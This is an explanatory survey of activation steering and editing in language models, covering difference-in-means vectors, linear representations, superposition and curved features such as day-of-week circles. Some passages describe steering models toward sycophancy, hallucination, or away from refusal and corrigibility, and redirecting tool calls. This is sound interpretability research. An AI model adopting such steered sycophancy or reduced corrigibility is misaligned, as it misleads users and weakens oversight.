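# Steering and editing the internal representations of language models: geometry and model size

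## What steering and editing do inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Between input and output, it computes a very large set of numbers that carry information about the text, such as what language it is in, whether its tone is friendly, and whether the answer being written flatters the person who asked. Steering means altering those numbers while the model runs to make a concept or behaviour stronger or weaker in the output. Editing aims for a more thorough or more lasting change, such as erasing a concept from the numbers or rewriting a stored fact. Both methods can control a model with little computation. They also serve as experiments, because if changing a number changes the answer, that number probably helped produce it.

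### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the example of the word "cat", which might be token 1777. A lookup table turns that number into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The list has 4,096 entries in Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model that much of the steering literature uses. ("7B" stands for seven billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed.) The vector passes through 32 layers, which change it based on the surrounding text. A last step converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats with the new token attached.

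The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. You can picture it as an arrow from the origin to a point in a 4,096-dimensional space called activation space.

Each layer of a language model reads the vector it receives for each token and adds to it rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector as the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. One part of each layer, attention, carries information from one token's stream to another's, while the other part works on each token separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Steering therefore needs little machinery, because a researcher can add a vector to the stream halfway through the model, just as a layer does, and every later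 layer takes the altered sum as its input.

### The difference-in-means recipe

The researcher still needs a vector that represents the concept, and usually gets one by taking a difference in means. The best-known form of this method is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

The recipe starts from contrasting examples. One question in Braun's data offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars after a week. To find a vector for short-sightedness, the researcher makes two copies of the question, one ending in the letter of the impatient answer and one ending in the letter of the patient answer. Nothing else differs. The model processes both copies, and the researcher records the activation at the answer letter, at some chosen layer, and subtracts the patient activation from the impatient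 one. Whatever the copies have in common, such as the topic of money, largely cancels. The letters themselves do not cancel within a pair, since "A" and "B" leave different traces, but they tend to average out over many pairs if the impatient answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. So the last step is to average the differences over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the i-th example with the behaviour, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation for its partner without it. The result equals the average positive activation minus the average negative one, hence the name. An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and Braun chose 250 per vector.

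Each layer yields its own vector, so researchers have to choose which to use. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and measured how far its vector moved the model's answers on held-out questions. In the 7B model, layer 13 and its neighbours worked best for all seven behaviours in the study. The best depth varies between models. Raj (2026) ran a similar search on four models in *How Far Can You Steer?* and found that layers 11 to 13 worked best in Llama 2 7B, but layers 17 to 19 of 28 worked best in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B.

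To steer, the researcher adds the vector to the residual stream at the chosen layer, for every token after the user's prompt:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α sets the strength, with positive values strengthening the behaviour and negative values weakening it. Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and tested it on Llama 2 7B with a prompt from a user who favoured eating only dessert at every meal. With α = 2 the reply praised the plan as creative and fun, while with α = −2 it declined to recommend the plan and brought up sugar, fat and a balanced diet. Effects on multiple-choice questions varied more. In the 13B model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) with α = 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. But adding the sycophancy vector slightly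 lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

Suppose activations had three entries instead of 4,096. For one question, the positive copy gives (4, 3, 5) and the negative copy gives (1, 2, 3), so subtracting the negative from the positive leaves (3, 1, 2). For a second question, the copies give (6, 1, 3) and (5, 0, 1), and the difference is (1, 1, 2). The average of the two differences is v = (2, 1, 2). If a new prompt produces the activation h = (8, 4, −1), the steered activation h + αv is (10, 5, 1) when α = 1 and (6, 3, −3) when α = −1.

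### Projecting out, replacing and changing weights

Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever the activation already contains. Projecting a direction out removes exactly as much as is there. The calculation uses the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results:

h′ = h − [(h·v) / (v·v)] v

In the example, h·v = 16 + 4 − 2 = 18 and v·v = 9, so the operation subtracts 2v and leaves (4, 2, −5). The dot product of that vector with v is zero, so it has no component along v. Subtracting v once, as in steering with α = −1, would have left half of the original component. If the activation had contained less of the concept, the same subtraction could have made the component negative.

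Replacing an activation is cruder because it overwrites the whole vector, discarding everything the original held along with the concept of interest. The replacement is often a vector recorded while the model processed a different prompt. Researchers use this method mostly to find out which activations matter for a given output.

None of these operations changes the model's weights, so switching them off restores the original model. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples in ten minutes on two graphics processors, and made a steering vector for it in less than five minutes on one. However, an engineer could build a steering vector into the weights permanently, because adding a fixed vector at every token has the same effect as changing a bias term, one of the constants among a layer's weights.

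### Measuring an intervention

The multiplier α means little by itself. Two steering vectors can differ greatly in length, and so can the activations at different layers or in different models, which means that α = 2 may be a nudge in one place and a shove in another. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. This is the relative strength:

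η = |α| ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of v (the square root of v·v) and r is the average activation length. In the three-entry example v has length 3. If activations at that layer typically have length 9, as h does, then α = 1 gives a relative strength of one third.

The layer and the strength together make up the operating point. Raj first chooses the layer, looking only at the effect on the behaviour, and then the strength, subject to a limit on how much accuracy the model may lose on three standard tests. Raj then freezes both before testing on new questions. This matters because if a researcher keeps adjusting the operating point until the final test looks good, the result reflects those adjustments as much as the effect of the vector.

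Stronger steering usually makes text less coherent, meaning less fluent and sensible. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because both human readers and GPT-4 judged that larger ones degraded the writing. Researchers often replace such judgements with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Raj's operating points raised perplexity by 6.6% on average, and the increase tended to grow with relative strength.

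Another tool, the linear probe, reads from activations without changing them. It is a simple classifier or regression that multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, for instance to predict whether a sentence is true. The probe's weights form a vector, which is another candidate direction for the concept. But a successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places this near the bottom of a scale of claims about a concept, well below the claim that the model uses the information to produce its answer. Testing that stronger claim requires an intervention.

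### Why high dimension matters

A list of 4,096 numbers encodes everything the model has computed about a token. Adding one vector to this list often does not destroy the other information in it, partly because of geometry. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

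If a vector of length 1 points in a random direction in d dimensions, its squared entries sum to 1 and all its entries have the same distribution. Each squared entry therefore averages 1/d, and a typical entry has size 1/√d. The cosine between this vector and any fixed direction has the same distribution as a single entry, because we can rotate the axes to make the fixed direction the first axis. So the cosine averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. In three dimensions that is 0.58, which allows almost any angle. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates 0.051 for 384 dimensions, which is about 3 degrees either side of a right angle. At 4,096 dimensions the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is less than one degree from a right angle.

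Unrelated directions are usually nearly perpendicular, so moving a representation along one barely changes its position along the other. Raj's control experiments are consistent with this. Across 109 operating points, the contrastive vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length changed it by less than half a point in each of the four models.

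A space of d dimensions holds only d directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but when d is large it holds far more if small cosines are acceptable. The exact number is hard to determine. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which researchers often cite here, implies that it grows exponentially with d, but *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) points out that the lemma guarantees little at the sizes of real models. In 768 dimensions, with cosines of up to one third allowed, it guarantees only about 13 directions, although 768 perpendicular ones exist. Luisto estimates that one can construct between a thousand and a hundred thousand directions there with cosines below 0.1.

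Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimated how many directions Llama 2 7B has room for, using a tolerance of 0.0645 inferred from the cosines between the model's token vectors. Only about 277 random directions would satisfy that tolerance, but about 40 million could if an optimiser pushed them apart. It seems safe to conclude that there is room for many more directions than dimensions, but the figure of 40 million is less certain. It extrapolates from a formula that Guha fitted to sets of at most 32,000 vectors, and it depends exponentially on the tolerance, which comes from token vectors and may not hold deeper in the model.

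### Superposition and interference

A network can represent more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions. This is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five independent features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

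The price is interference. If the activation is a sum of feature directions wⱼ of length 1, each multiplied by the value fⱼ of its feature, then reading along the direction of feature i gives

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all j other than i

The second term is cross-talk from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to wᵢ. Shi and colleagues work through the case of three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, where each pair has a cosine of −½. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A network that sets negative values to zero, as many do, recovers the correct values exactly. If all three features are active with equal values, their contributions sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that activation from one with no active features. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, with few active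 at once, and badly when many are active.

Interference complicates both probing and steering. Shi and colleagues show that two sparse features can share a single dimension, one as the positive half and one as the negative half. A decoder with a cut-off at zero then reads both almost perfectly, while the best linear probe never explains more than half of the variation in either. A poor probe score is thus weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. For steering, the formula implies that a push along one direction also shifts the reading of every feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. The network may filter out these shifts while they are small, as it does with ordinary interference, but they grow in proportion to α and can become too large to filter. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to full-sized models, and Elhage and colleagues were careful not to generalise far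 from their toy networks.

Researchers disagree about what makes an intervention work. One view, which grows out of the linear representation hypothesis, is that concepts are directions in activation space, so an intervention depends on finding the right vector and calibrating the operating point. Other researchers start from evidence that a model's natural activations for some concepts lie on curves or surfaces, known as activation manifolds, and argue that an intervention must follow that shape instead of cutting across it in a straight line. A third view is that model size determines whether an intervention works. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) tested this by applying contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

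## The case that concepts are directions

The idea that a concept is a direction is older than today's language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues studied word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language software assigned to words, and found regular differences among them. For example, the step from "king" to "queen" ran roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", so one direction seemed to represent the change from male to female. The linear representation hypothesis extends this finding to high-level concepts in a language model's activations, such as whether a text is in French or whether an answer is honest. If the hypothesis holds, a researcher can read a concept with one dot product and change it by adding a single vector to the activations.

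### Three meanings of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that researchers used "linear" in three senses. In the subspace sense, the differences between matched pairs of words, such as king and queen, all point in the same direction. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the probability of the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others.

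A direction that predicts a concept well may not steer that concept alone. If the French text in a training set were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to rely partly on gender. It would still predict the language well, but adding its direction to the activations might also change the gender of the people in the text.

Park and colleagues proved how the senses connect at the very end of a model, where the mathematics is simple. The model has by then turned the context into a final activation λ. It also holds an output embedding γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary (treating words as single tokens), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Dividing the probabilities of two words and taking the logarithm gives

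log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose the subspace sense holds, so that every male–female pair of output embeddings differs along one direction, γ_W. Then the log ratio on the left is a linear function of the activation, with the same direction for every pair and only the scale varying. So the subspace sense implies the measurement sense. Unlike a trained probe, γ_W is not affected by accidental correlations in the training text.

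Intervening on a concept requires a direction, λ_W, in the space of final activations. Park and colleagues define it using pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", that differ in the target concept but not in any concept independent of it. Two concepts are independent, or "causally separable", if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable because both start from English and lead to different languages.

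Adding cλ_W to the activation changes the log ratio for gender by an amount proportional to c(λ_W·γ_W), and the log ratio for any other concept Z by an amount proportional to c(λ_W·γ_Z). For λ_W to be a clean steering vector, λ_W·γ_W must therefore be positive, and λ_W·γ_Z must be zero for every Z that is causally separable from W. The direction used to read a concept generally does not meet both conditions, so the best probe and the best steering vector can differ.

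### A distance fitted to the model

Converting the reading direction into the steering direction requires a way to measure angles, which training does not supply. If we multiply every output embedding by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the inverse of A's transpose, all the products λ·γ stay the same. The model gives the same probabilities, but the angles between its concept directions can change. A cosine of 0.6 between two concepts might therefore reflect only the arbitrary coordinates that training produced. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more generally that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

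Park and colleagues choose their angles by a principle: causally separable concepts should be perpendicular. They call a dot product with this property a causal inner product. Finding one directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts, so they add an assumption about vocabulary. If we draw a word at random from the model's vocabulary and learn that it is French, we learn almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a formula that needs only the output embeddings:

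⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

Σ is the covariance matrix of the output embeddings, which records how much each embedding entry varies across the vocabulary and how the entries vary together. The steering direction is λ_W = Σ⁻¹γ_W. Equivalently, one can multiply every output embedding by Σ^(−1/2) and then use the ordinary dot product, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does for concepts in several languages.

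To see what the correction does, suppose the output embeddings have two uncorrelated entries, with variances 4 and 1 across the vocabulary. Let the gender direction be (2, 1) and the language direction (2, −1). Their ordinary dot product is 3 and their cosine is 0.6, so they look closely related. The causal inner product divides each term by its variance, giving 4/4 − 1/1 = 0, so the two directions are perpendicular under it. Steering by adding the gender direction itself would raise the log ratio for gender by 5 and for language by 3. Adding the corrected vector Σ⁻¹γ_W = (½, 1) raises gender by 2 and leaves language unchanged.

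Even the formal version of the linear view, then, replaces ordinary distance with a distance fitted to the model. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue for following curves, pointing to concepts such as the days of the week, and say that straight-line steering assumes ordinary Euclidean geometry. That description fits common practice, in which researchers add a difference in means without any correction, but not Park and colleagues' theory. The real disagreement is whether the measure of distance may change from place to place. A causal inner product uses one matrix everywhere, so the path from one value of a concept to another remains a straight line.

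Many matrices satisfy the theorem, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among them, so they take the simplest. The theorem also assumes that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, object that a model may have more independent concepts than dimensions, and then no inner product can make them all perpendicular. They keep the idea that concepts are fixed directions but let the directions overlap, which fits the evidence on superposition better than strict perpendicularity does.

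### Testing the formal version

Park and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb tenses, plurals, capital cities and pairs of languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the difference between the pair's two word vectors pointed the same way. For 26 of the concepts, these differences matched the estimated direction much more closely than differences between random words did. The relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats", did not appear to have a linear representation, perhaps because a bus has many parts and "seats" is only one possible answer.

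The measurement result also held for whole passages. The French–Spanish direction, computed only from pairs of single words, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male–female direction did not.

To test intervention, the researchers took 15 contexts in which "king" was the most likely next word and added the male-to-female vector λ_W at increasing strengths. The log ratio of "queen" to "king" rose, while the ratio of "King" to "king" stayed about the same, so the vector changed gender without changing capitalisation. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word at a strength of 0.2, and by 0.4 "king" had dropped out of the top five. In one of the other contexts, "woman" became the most likely next word instead of "queen", which suggests that the vector acts on the whole concept rather than one particular word.

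The evidence for the inner product is weaker. Most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under it, but in Llama 2 most were also nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. The choice of inner product mattered for some concepts, such as the difference between common and rare words, and it mattered much more in Google's Gemma 2B, where ordinary angles did not reflect meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical reply to this work and its sequel, argues that the same perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so finding that concepts are too is poor evidence for the theory. The intervention results are better evidence, because a random vector would not change the model's output from "king" to "queen".

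In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to concepts that have no natural opposite, such as being an animal. They represented each of these concepts as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction, and estimated more than 900 such vectors in Gemma and Llama 3. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a theorem that if several models give the same output probabilities, then under certain conditions a linear property holds in all of them or in none. So linearity need not be an accident of training, although angles can be.

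However, all of Park and colleagues' proofs and tests concern the final activation and the output embeddings. They say they do not address the middle layers, where most researchers steer. A vector added there still has to pass through many layers of nonlinear computation. No theorem guarantees that moving an activation in a straight line will have a straightforward effect, so the case for directions in the middle layers rests on experiments.

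### The founding demonstrations

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the first of these methods, Activation Addition, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. It needs only two short prompts, and makes a vector by subtracting the activations for one from those for the other, such as "Hate" from "Love". They added a vector for weddings to the activations of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the best layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also improved the model's predictions on real sentences about weddings without worsening its performance on unrelated ones. Steering had a more modest effect on toxic language. It lowered the average toxicity score of Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter OPT from 0.134 to 0.112 and made its text somewhat less fluent.

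In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on the attention heads of LLaMA 7B, the small units that make up the attention part of each layer. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods. The probes identified true answers with an accuracy 40 percentage points above that of the model's own answers. To narrow this gap, the researchers selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their activations towards truth at every new token. This raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, though pushing for truthfulness could make the answers less helpful. Shifting along the difference in means worked better than shifting along the probe's own direction, as one would expect from Park and colleagues' distinction between reading and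 steering directions.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a broader approach, which was to study patterns across whole layers. Most earlier attempts to understand neural networks had started from individual neurons and connections. Zou and colleagues developed methods for finding and changing the patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty and emotions. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reported that the approach materially improved performance on TruthfulQA, but conceded that full transparency and control were still some way off.

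Panickssery and colleagues, who developed contrastive activation addition, the last of the 2023 methods, checked whether activations separated by behaviour before any steering. For refusal in Llama 2 7B, examples with and without the behaviour were mixed at layer 9 but formed visibly separate clusters at layer 10, shortly before the depth at which steering worked best. This is consistent with reading and steering depending on the same representation. Adding a vector could also work where an instruction failed. In the 13B model, a system prompt asking for hallucinated answers lowered their average probability from 0.54 to 0.52, whereas adding the vector without a system prompt raised it to 0.78.

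In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models also depends largely on a single direction.

### Persona vectors and tool calls

More recent work has made vectors easier to produce and has tried them on more consequential decisions. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the researcher supplies only a plain-language description of the trait. An automatic process then produces activations with and without the trait, and the persona vector is their difference in means. Subtracting it may help when fine-tuning has accidentally changed a model's character, and projecting activations onto it lets developers monitor the trait without changing anything. Later researchers built ten such vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions, and found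 that they could combine traits by adding vectors. This follows naturally from the linear view and would be hard to explain if each trait needed its own complicated intervention.

A model acting as an agent calls tools, which are outside programs that do things like look up the weather or send a message. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a vector to a model's activations could change which tool it called. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the end of two or three example requests. To switch a model from tool A to tool B, they subtracted A's average from B's, multiplied the difference by 0.7 and added the result once, at the last token of the prompt.

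The main experiment used 15 invented tools and all 210 ordered pairs of them, with a new request for each source tool. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering produced the full name of the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three of the 210 pairs.

The failures came from where and when Wu and colleagues applied the vector, not from the direction itself. They steered at the last layer, where the vector can affect only the first token of the answer, and the names of four tools began with the same token, "get". Steering a weather request towards the news tool therefore promoted "get", which the model was going to write anyway, and the model then completed the name of the weather tool. The researchers calculated that the shared token made steering impossible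 for 45 of the 210 pairs. In the best models, steering worked for 161 to 163 of the remaining 165. When the researchers gave every tool a distinct first token, the four "get" tools became as easy to reach as the others.

However, these successes may reveal little about how a model selects a tool, because at the last layer the vector might only raise the score of the target's first token. Wu and colleagues accept this explanation for the last layer, where writing the first token outright did at least as well on every model. To test earlier layers, they compared the steering vector with a direction designed only to raise the score of the target's name, and the steering vector switched more calls in the middle layers of three models. They also removed every part of the steering vector that aligned with the output directions of the 15 tools. At the middle layers where steering had its largest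 advantage, 92% to 100% of the switches survived, but at the last layer the trimmed vector switched at most 2 of the 210 pairs. So the middle-layer vectors carry some information about the choice of tool itself, at least in these three models.

Steering worked less well on real software. With new wordings of the requests, the eight models called the target in 31% to 53% of trials. With up to 150 tools on the list, the rate at which the three models wrote the target's full name fell to between 20% and 25%, although at least 90% of the misses began with the right first word. A success in these tests meant only that the model wrote the target's name, since most targets did not suit the request. As Wu and colleagues increased the steering strength, the activation moved smoothly towards the target, but the tool call switched at a single point.

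### Steering adds to the log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for such sudden flips in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They argue that if a model represents a concept as a direction, each unit of steering should add a fixed amount to the concept's log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't. Park and colleagues' equation gives this result exactly for the final activation. Bigelow and colleagues tested whether it also holds for contrastive activation addition at whichever layer worked best.

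The same step in log-odds changes a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. Adding 2.2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 10% to 50%, and adding 2.2 again raises it to 90%. A third addition raises it by only about nine points more. Plotted against steering strength, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Near the middle, a small change in strength can reverse the typical answer, even though nothing abrupt has happened inside the model.

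The experiments used five sets of 1,000 statements, each set describing a persona such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. The model said whether each statement was something it would say. The researchers varied the steering multiplier α and also the number N of example answers in the prompt, from 0 to 128, since a model that sees many answers in character tends to continue in character. They predicted that the two influences would add:

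log-odds = aα + b + gN^(1−k)

Here b is the model's initial inclination towards the persona, a and g set the strength of the two influences, and k lets each further example count for less. After these constants were fitted to part of the data, the formula predicted average behaviour at the multipliers left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B. Results were nearly the same in Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

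A high correlation is not very surprising when four adjustable constants describe a smooth curve. A harder test was to predict how many examples the model would need at each steering strength before the persona became the more likely answer, and the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.97. This is good evidence that steering has a regular, additive effect on a model's average behaviour. The theory also implies that the vector adds the same amount for every input, which averages can't confirm.

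The rule holds only for a limited range of steering multipliers, between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With stronger steering, the answers drifted towards an even split between yes and no, whatever the prompt contained. In a smaller model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the concept nonlinearly or not at all, or that their method may have produced a poor vector.

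### What the linear view predicts

A supporter of the linear view would start with the second of these explanations. They would argue that most concepts a model represents have a good direction, and that steering fails when the researcher estimates that direction badly or chooses the wrong layer, token or strength. Better data and a more careful choice of these settings should therefore help. If this view is right, the effect on the log-odds should be proportional to the multiplier within the working range, and independent concepts should barely change. The failure with the "get" tools, for example, disappeared without any change to the basic method. Some failures may also occur because a good vector exists but takes too long to find.

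This reasoning can excuse any failure, because nobody can try every vector. Gao and colleagues reject it in part. They accept that concepts are directions but argue that the directions overlap, so the same vector will help with one input and hinder with another, however well it is estimated. An experiment would count against the linear view only if researchers searched hard for a direction, over several layers and strengths, and still found that pushing activations in a straight line never worked where some other intervention did.

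## The case that steering must follow curved structure

A scale from rude to polite has two ends, and one direction can represent it. The days of the week form a cycle, so a model that placed them along a line would have to put two neighbouring days, such as Sunday and Monday, at opposite ends. Some researchers argue that steering often goes wrong because, for concepts like this one, pushing activations in a straight line moves them through regions where the model's own activations never lie.

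### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes without choosing the concepts in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and express each activation as a sum of a few of them. If a model represents a concept as a circle, the dictionary tends to contain many similar directions that point to different parts of it, so the researchers grouped similar directions and examined what each group represented. In GPT-2, three of the groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

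Many two-dimensional patterns consist of two simpler features that either vary independently, like a place's latitude and longitude, or never occur together, like breeds of dog. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into features of either kind. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possibilities for its vertical position. On a score based on this definition, the GPT-2 circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret, and they could not tell whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

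Circles refute the claim that each concept has a single direction, but they do not refute every version of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat plane, so two perpendicular directions completely describe any day of the week.

To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions. The researchers then fitted a circle to the activations at the day's token, moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything else in it with an average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day. When they also varied the distance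 from the centre, the answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 also has a circle for weekdays but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can do the task.

### What a straight line does to a circle

Place the seven days at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart, so Thursday is 154.3 degrees from Monday. The straight line between them passes closest to the centre at its midpoint, where its distance from the centre is

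cos(154.3° / 2) = 0.22

No day lies at the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.81 away, almost the distance between neighbouring days (0.87), and the farthest, Saturday, is 1.22 away. An activation at the midpoint is therefore not much closer to one day than to another. An activation moving around the circle from Monday to Thursday would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

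The push can also end in the wrong place. If we take the vector from Monday to Thursday and add it to Tuesday, we should get Friday, which is three days later. Instead, the result lies 1.76 from the centre, at an angle closer to Thursday than to Friday. No single vector moves every day forward by three places, because the direction of the step depends on the starting day, but a rotation by 154.3 degrees works for all of them. For a concept with this shape, the difference in means between two values does not transfer to other pairs.

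### Where the curves come from

Researchers have found other curved structures. GPT-2's learned vectors for positions in a text form a helix. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported a helix for numbers, and Gurnee and colleagues described a rippled curve that a model uses to count the characters in a line of text, which helps it place line breaks.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace many of these shapes to patterns in ordinary text. They start with word-embedding models, which learn word vectors from a table of how often each pair of words occurs together, compared with chance. For two months, this number depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. The part of the table that covers the months therefore looks the same if we shift every month forward by one. The mathematics of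 such tables is well known: their eigenvectors, the patterns from which the embedding builds its coordinates, are sine and cosine waves. If x is the time of year, running from −1 to 1, the coordinates of a month are proportional to

(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

The amplitudes a₁, a₂, … shrink as the frequency of the waves increases, so the first two coordinates dominate. These trace a circle, and the later ones add ripples. For a sequence that does not wrap around, such as historical years, similar calculations give an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word embeddings and inside large language models.

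After the researchers deleted every count of two months occurring together, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which has other meanings). The circle remains because the time of year affects counts throughout the vocabulary. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse.

The same theory explains why a linear probe can succeed on a curved concept. The probe can recover the year quite accurately from points on a curve by combining enough of the waves, so a good probe score is not evidence that the concept lies along a line.

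Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the months arranged in a circle in a simpler network. The network compressed a record of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage into 1,000 numbers, then tried to reconstruct the record. Overlap between features helped it do this, whereas in the toy models of superposition that Elhage and colleagues studied, overlap was mostly noise to be filtered out. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so giving them similar directions made the presence of one word evidence for the other. When the network had more dimensions and so compressed the record less, the months' directions became closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

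Prieto and colleagues distinguish this kind of circle from one that a network learns in order to calculate. A network trained on clock arithmetic also develops circles because sines and cosines are useful for computing the answer, even though every pair of numbers is equally common in its training data. In a similar experiment, a network learned to identify whether one US city lay in a particular direction from another, such as north-west. Keeping only the activation directions that represented map coordinates preserved 93% accuracy, while removing them cut it to 22%. A circle that comes from word statistics might have no such role. Researchers have to move activations along a curve to learn whether it affects what a model does.

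### Manifold steering

Wurgaft and colleagues, many of them from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of question, about days ("What day is four days after Monday?"), months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. Each answer is a single token, and the possible answers have a known order.

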